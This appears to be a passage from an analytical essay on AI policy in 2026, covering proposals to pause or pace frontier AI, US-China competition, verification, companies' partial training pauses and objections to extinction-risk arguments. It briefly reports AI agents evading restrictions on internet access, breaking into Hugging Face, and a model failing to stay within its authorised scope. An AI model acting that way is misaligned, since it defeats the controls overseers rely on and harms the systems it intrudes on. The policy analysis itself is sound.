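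California's government went further and recommended that the state be able to cap the computing power a company uses for AI systems that do AI research. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state is better placed to act than Congress, because its governor and legislature broadly agree and Trump cannot veto its laws. Companies also could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. Wiblin thinks any such limit has to be in force within nine months. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and opponents could still challenge a law in court.

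### The administration's case against slowing down

The Trump administration opposes slowing down mainly because of China. Roll Call reports that Trump said in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China by a lot. He told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

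The fuller argument is that if only American companies slow down, Chinese companies will build superintelligence anyway, perhaps a little later. The danger of losing control would remain, American officials could not inspect the developers, and an authoritarian government might gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei accepts much of this. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building superintelligence first. His other two reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

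thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. That question separates his reasons, because the fear of authoritarian states would no longer apply if China took part, while the other two reasons would remain.

The argument from competition is strongest if the winner can control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first country to build a superintelligence will be the first to lose control of one, so winning has no advantage. People who are less certain than either side should value victory in proportion to their confidence that the winner would stay in control. Trump's claim that America leads by a lot also weakens his conclusion, since a long lead would let American companies slow down and still stay ahead.

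China has officially responded by agreeing to talks. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. These measures don't oblige either country to slow down, but they make it harder to argue that China won't discuss the subject.

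American voters seem to favour more caution than the administration does. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent say it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. These answers show a general preference for safety, but not how many people would still support a slowdown if they expected China to overtake the United States as a result.

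### Whether a pause would have helped in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies announced such a pause. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company that July.

Amodei writes that the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of capability.

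The 2023 letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. It also called for developers to help policymakers create regulators, track large stocks of computing power, and set up systems for auditing and liability. Most of this work would have required no experiments on powerful models.

Whether the extra time would have been useful therefore depends on the kind of work. Alignment researchers need models capable enough to teach them much. A six-month pause before such models exist delays both these models and dangerous ones by six months, so researchers gain no extra time to work with suitable models before dangerous ones arrive. A six-month pause after suitable models exist delays only the dangerous ones, so researchers gain the full six months. People building institutions gain six months in either case, because they can start before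 suitable models exist.

This supports Amodei on timing. The two pauses would do about the same harm, since each delays every later benefit of AI by six months, but the later one helps both researchers and legislators. The comparison assumes that people can still arrange a pause after S. The entrenchment that Collingridge described is a reason to doubt this, because far more money and more users will by then depend on continued progress.

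The history since 2023 suggests that legislators lacked will more than time. Britain set up a government body to test AI models in 2023 without a pause, and Biden issued his reporting order without one, though Trump later revoked the order. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026, after more than seven times the six months the letter asked for. Another six months alone would probably not have changed that.

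Amodei gives uncertainty about AI's risks as a reason for the delay. That uncertainty explains why nobody wrote detailed testing rules in 2023, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of inspectors, a register of large computing clusters, or legal authority to halt a training run. These measures would be useful whatever form the danger took, and would make a slowdown easier to enforce now.

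The claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is also uncertain. Researchers learned a lot from OpenAI's agents within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests more time with current models would be productive. But extra time would not guarantee any breakthroughs that alignment may require. The benefit also depends on whether companies give researchers the staff and computing power to use the time. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are to follow.

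### Rivals who carry on

A slowdown could fail because competitors ignore it. If every company most wants to continue while the others stop, a voluntary agreement will break down without penalties. But if each company would prefer a general slowdown to a general race, and races only because it fears stopping alone, reliable information about the others may be enough to make an agreement hold. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Samuel Marks's remark that Anthropic's staff carry on partly because they think rivals are less responsible also fits the second case, while the commercial incentives he mentioned fit the first.

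American companies that want to cooperate also have to worry about competition law. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, the word Mark Zuckerberg used in response to Amodei's September essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies fear antitrust scrutiny even if they cooperate only on safety, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they would permit. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

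American law cannot bind Chinese companies, so the size of the American lead matters. Let ℓ be the lead in months, d the length of an American slowdown during which progress stops completely, and s the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work. Then

remaining lead = ℓ − d(1 − s)

Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States had a nine-month lead and slowed down by twelve months, it would end up three months behind if Chinese progress were entirely independent of American work, but three months ahead if half of that progress depended on it.

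Nobody has measured s, but it is probably above zero. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American models and algorithms. This dependence would weaken as the gap closed, because there would be less to copy. The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. Freedom Bunker notes that a Chinese model published in November, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one capability index, although a single index can miss important differences.

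Amodei answers that the United States can lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, and thezvi supports three bills on chips. Lau and colleagues describe a push in Congress in November for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Wiblin thinks such controls would give the United States more leverage in negotiating an AI treaty. They could also make a treaty harder to reach, because a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that pacing was meant to make the American lead permanent.

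### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A halt to large training runs is the easiest kind of slowdown to verify, because the runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A limit on capabilities is much harder to verify, because a company could honour a ban on large runs and still improve its models through better algorithms, which researchers can test on fewer chips and satellites cannot detect. This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key step. But thezvi reports that evaluators do not yet have the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

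Lifland and colleagues propose rules that auditors could check more easily. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to run models for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Because a company could pass off capabilities research as safety work, the rules would also require it to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so that any advance would also help its competitors.

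Their ideal system would instead limit risk directly. For example, a company might have to keep the existential risk from its work below 1 per cent a month. Over a year this would permit a total risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent

which is far more than most people would accept from a power station or an airline. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, and that officials could apply the rule incompetently or maliciously.

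Inspectors who checked foreign data centres under an international agreement might learn commercial or military secrets. Some people who want a treaty against superintelligence accept this risk. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would go without some benefits of AI, because they think racing is more dangerous.

### Catching up after a pause

Progress does not stop completely when training stops. Manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, so the first model a company trains after a pause may be much better than the last one before it. If developers immediately recover a share k of the progress they missed, a pause of d months leaves a lasting delay of only

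d × (1 − k)

If a pause lasts twelve months and k is one half, the lasting delay is six months. The other six months of progress arrive in a single jump when training restarts. The jump could be more dangerous than steady improvement, because researchers would have no chance to study the intermediate models in which problems might first have appeared. A pause can still be worthwhile if people use the full twelve months to prepare.

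The obvious remedy is to limit the speed of progress after the pause as well. Lifland and colleagues treat a complete halt as a stopgap. Companies would then resume training under limits on how they use their computing power, and officials would measure capabilities and adjust the limits if progress was too fast. Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep k low by restricting chips and research on algorithms. Their approach would work better against a sudden jump, but governments would have to police a great deal of ordinary computer science.

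The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause training and then require approvals. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Depending on the rules the new department wrote, it could approve a much larger training run as soon as the pause ended.

### What the companies have done

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable response to rivals who keep developing AI. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American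 companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new policy may seldom lead to a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped parts of their work in the months that followed. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI announced a wider halt in September after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

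| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | How long for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From September, until it was confident of additional safeguards |
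| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From November, until it was better at detecting misuse |

None of these was the kind of pause the 2023 letter requested. Each covered only part of one company's work, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI's September halt was the broadest, and the company set a condition for ending it instead of a date. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

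Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest example of a company buying time before a specific danger has appeared. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. It also quotes a critic who suspected that Anthropic had merely missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which explained it as protection against theft of the company's model. That disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the story for its November essay, although the company also had a commercial reason to prevent theft.

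Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Competitors meanwhile carried on. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released two of its own on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told CNBC.

In June the American government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports, even though the administration opposes a general slowdown. This was the most forceful interruption of the year, and it gives some support to the claim by Lifland and colleagues that the government could impose pacing at short notice. But a halt to training would be harder to verify than the withdrawal of a model, which customers notice immediately, because outsiders might not discover for months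 that a company had secretly continued.

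## Objections to urgency as a political argument

Someone could accept all five premises and still think it a mistake to campaign on them. Talk of extinction might push other harms off the agenda, enrich the companies that issue the warnings, or help governments gain powers that voters would otherwise refuse them. It might also stop persuading people if they hear it too often. None of this would show that AI is safe, because a true warning can have bad effects. But people who want urgent action have to consider the effects of their argument as well as whether it is sound.

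### Distraction from present harms

A few weeks after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial as typical of critics who think extinction gets too much attention, and asks why people cannot care about both kinds of risk.

The critics' best answer is that attention and money are limited. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence has less time for software that wrongly stops people's benefits, and foundations face the same trade-off with grants. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article adds that people in poorer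 countries have the most to lose from present harms, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection's causal claim into parts. Critics have to show that some harmful change happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it drew attention from present harms. For example, investment in AI rose as the warnings spread, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both.

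The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated AI's possible effects.

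The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
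| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Participants became more worried about existential risk without becoming consistently less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for June of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

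The experiments cannot show what happens in legislatures or foundations. Participants could rate every danger nine out of ten without having to choose among them, whereas a legislature has a fixed number of days and a funder has a fixed budget. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

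The agenda of the incoming Congress appears to cover present harms as well as extinction. Crowell & Moring list plans on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights alongside the proposed ban on superintelligence. Senator Mark Warner, for instance, wants a fund for retraining workers. Total attention to AI seems to have grown enough for both subjects. But the list cannot show how much more Congress would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the objection still applies wherever a budget is fixed.

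### What the companies gain

AI companies could profit from warnings about existential risk. The warnings can make their products sound powerful and therefore worth buying, and rules written in response might burden rivals more than the company that asked for them.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines "deep hype" as exaggerated promises of a transformed civilisation, set in a future too distant and undefined for anyone to check them now. Deep hype can hold attention and investment for years, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. On this account, investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty.

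This is a plausible explanation of why people fund companies that have yet to make a profit. But the paper is theoretical and relies on statements by people in the industry, so it does not measure whether warnings of extinction attract money. The explanation also fits claims made in 2026 less well than those made in 2023, because outsiders can check a record of agents breaking into Hugging Face or a forecast that names a year.

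In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a stronger case because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He replied to Amodei's September essay within a week, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that Amodei's fears clearly come second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already carries out the tests and audits that Amodei wants governments to require of everyone. He also thinks Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way.

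Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff working beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if investors in Anthropic paid them a matching salary, they would hardly be independent. He expects something like the relationship between Arthur Andersen and the energy company Enron, whose books the accounting firm approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

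In his November outline, Amodei partly answered this by proposing a federal law that included embedded evaluators. His answer is less convincing because the draft bill Anthropic had shown lawmakers in October was weaker than one already before Congress.

Anthropic and OpenAI also paused training and delayed models in 2026, accepting costs that a pure marketing campaign would not require. This is evidence of sincerity, but not very strong evidence, because the costs are small compared with what a successful share offering could raise, and a reputation for caution may itself appeal to investors and customers. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to describe its risks, since investors can sue over dangers it concealed. Self-interest can therefore lead companies to give accurate warnings as well as exaggerated ones.

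The objection that warnings about AI serve commercial interests does not explain warnings from people who gain nothing from AI sales. Coxon gave up equity, Hinton left Google, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the work that makes the companies valuable. Campaigners also have interests, since they sell books and raise donations, but those interests do not depend on Anthropic's share price.

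Whether regulation favours the large companies depends on the rule. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall only on very large developers. Small rivals are exempt from them, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models would also be far stricter than the one Anthropic now imposes on itself. But a duty to hire evaluators would favour a company that already pays for them, because its costs would rise little while its competitors had to start paying. Karpf points to an alternative from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would not require new legislation, but liability mostly applies after the harm has happened, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

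Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's evidence of acceleration, so it is reasonable to ask what the company gains from withholding it. Readers don't need to know OpenAI's motives to judge how its agents got into Hugging Face, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did.

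### Emergency politics

Frightened people may accept measures they would otherwise oppose. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later relied on it to secretly collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, a practice the public learned of only in 2013.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe a process they call securitization. A speaker declares that something people value faces a threat to its survival and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify emergency measures such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rights. Otherwise, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The thing under threat might be a state, a culture or an economy, so "existential" has a wider meaning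 in their theory than in Bostrom's or Ord's definitions.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde examine what happens when people treat an issue as a matter of survival, whether or not the threat is real. They generally think it better to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and officials have to explain themselves.

The statement of May 2023 had several features of an attempt at securitization. Its signatories had authority, they said humanity was at risk, and they compared AI to nuclear war. But they asked only that the risk be made a global priority, which ordinary politics can do. Some proposals of 2026 go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would suspend a model by "emergency order". Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards or deploy unauthorised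 systems. Opponents of slowing down can make the same kind of argument, presenting China as the threat and safety rules as the procedure that takes too long.

Belsunces Gonçalves worries more about private power than about the state, and argues that urgency makes regulation look obsolete and technology executives look like the rightful guardians of the future. Coxon described a similar belief at Anthropic, that the company had to build superintelligence first.

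Emergency powers meant to prevent one existential catastrophe could make another more likely. A government that secretly controlled the most capable models to keep them safe would also control the tools a small group could use to make its rule permanent. Secrecy would also slow safety research. Other developers could learn from the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI and METR published accounts of it, which they could not have done if officials had classified the records.

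Supporters of urgent action can reply that some emergencies are real, and that a theory which sets aside whether a threat exists cannot show that an emergency measure is unjustified. They can also argue that preparation is the best protection against panic. Legislators who define emergency powers in advance can add time limits, hearings and appeals, as the FRONTIER Act does to some extent, while a government that waited for a disaster would have to improvise its powers within days. The objection is therefore strongest against secret or open-ended powers and hardly applies to disclosure laws, which give the public more to scrutinise.

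### Near dates and false alarms

Many of the warnings of 2026 included dates. Christiano said AI systems could take over within 18 months, a period that will end in about May 2028. If those dates pass without a catastrophe, people may ignore the next warning even if it is better founded.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The comparison with AI warnings is imperfect, because people hear tornado warnings often enough to learn how reliable they are and can check them by looking outside.

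A missed date is evidence against the risk, but how much it should change a person's mind depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will ever cause an existential catastrophe and, if it does, a one-in-four chance that this happens within five years. After five quiet years, the probability should fall to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 per cent

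If the same person had been 90 per cent sure that any catastrophe would come within five years, it should fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2 per cent

A decade without a catastrophe would nearly refute a confident short-term forecast, but it would be only weak evidence against the view that the danger could come at any time this century.

The record of warnings looks worse than it is for two reasons. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so every such forecast that people can look back on will have been wrong. A good warning can also look foolish when precautions prevent the harm. Engineers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. These points don't show that any particular forecaster is right, but they are reasons to judge forecasters by their predictions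 about earlier milestones, such as whether agents evade controls or models speed up research.

The public may also remember warnings as firmer than they were. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* is a scenario, and the book's claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) reports that chief executives at a Yale summit in 2023 said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. That period runs from 2028 to 2033, so nobody can yet call the warning a false alarm.

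People who issue warnings can limit the damage by attaching a probability to each date and saying in advance what would change their minds. An event given a 10 per cent chance should usually not happen. But "more than 10 per cent within a decade" easily becomes "AI will kill us all" in a headline, and the forecaster may later be blamed for the headline.

### Whether the public was persuaded

In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They blamed people's reluctance to think about death, the difficulty of imagining exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to people's own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence opinion on AI, so they have a professional interest in the question, though they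 would not obviously prefer this answer.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026 fits their account. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both.

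Pollsters ran new surveys after Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
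| | There is a significant risk that it will | 20% |
| | There is a moderate risk that it will | 26% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% |
| | Somewhat concerned | 35% |

The questions differ too much for these figures to be read as a rise from 27 per cent to 63 and then 73. A person can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking it likely, or be somewhat concerned about a possibility they consider remote. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the largest total from the Politico poll in its headline. Without the people who chose "moderate", the figure is 37 per cent.

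Questions that pollsters have repeated show less movement. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the first extinction warnings, so it is impossible to say how much the warnings contributed. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs did grow, from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent.

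Loss of control is also not what worries people most. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar order in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

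Support for stopping AI depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47 per cent chose that and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

The November elections were the first in which AI was a major issue, and Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address it. The evidence for a mandate is largely an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring say the question was about AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin say in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that it was about data centres alone. In either case, the combined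 56 per cent does not measure fear of extinction.

It also does not measure how AI ranked against other issues, because voters could call more than one issue major. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living major, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). CBS News (2026) reports that when voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

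*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain why in their own words, opponents cited environmental damage in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers, which may include some fear of catastrophe. In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres.

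CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres nearby. Some winners campaigned on both issues, including William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan and had opposed local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. But legislators who want to keep these voters could satisfy many of them with lower electricity bills and help for displaced workers, without passing any law on loss of control over AI. On this evidence, present concerns seem at least as likely to crowd out extinction risk in the new Congress as the other way round.
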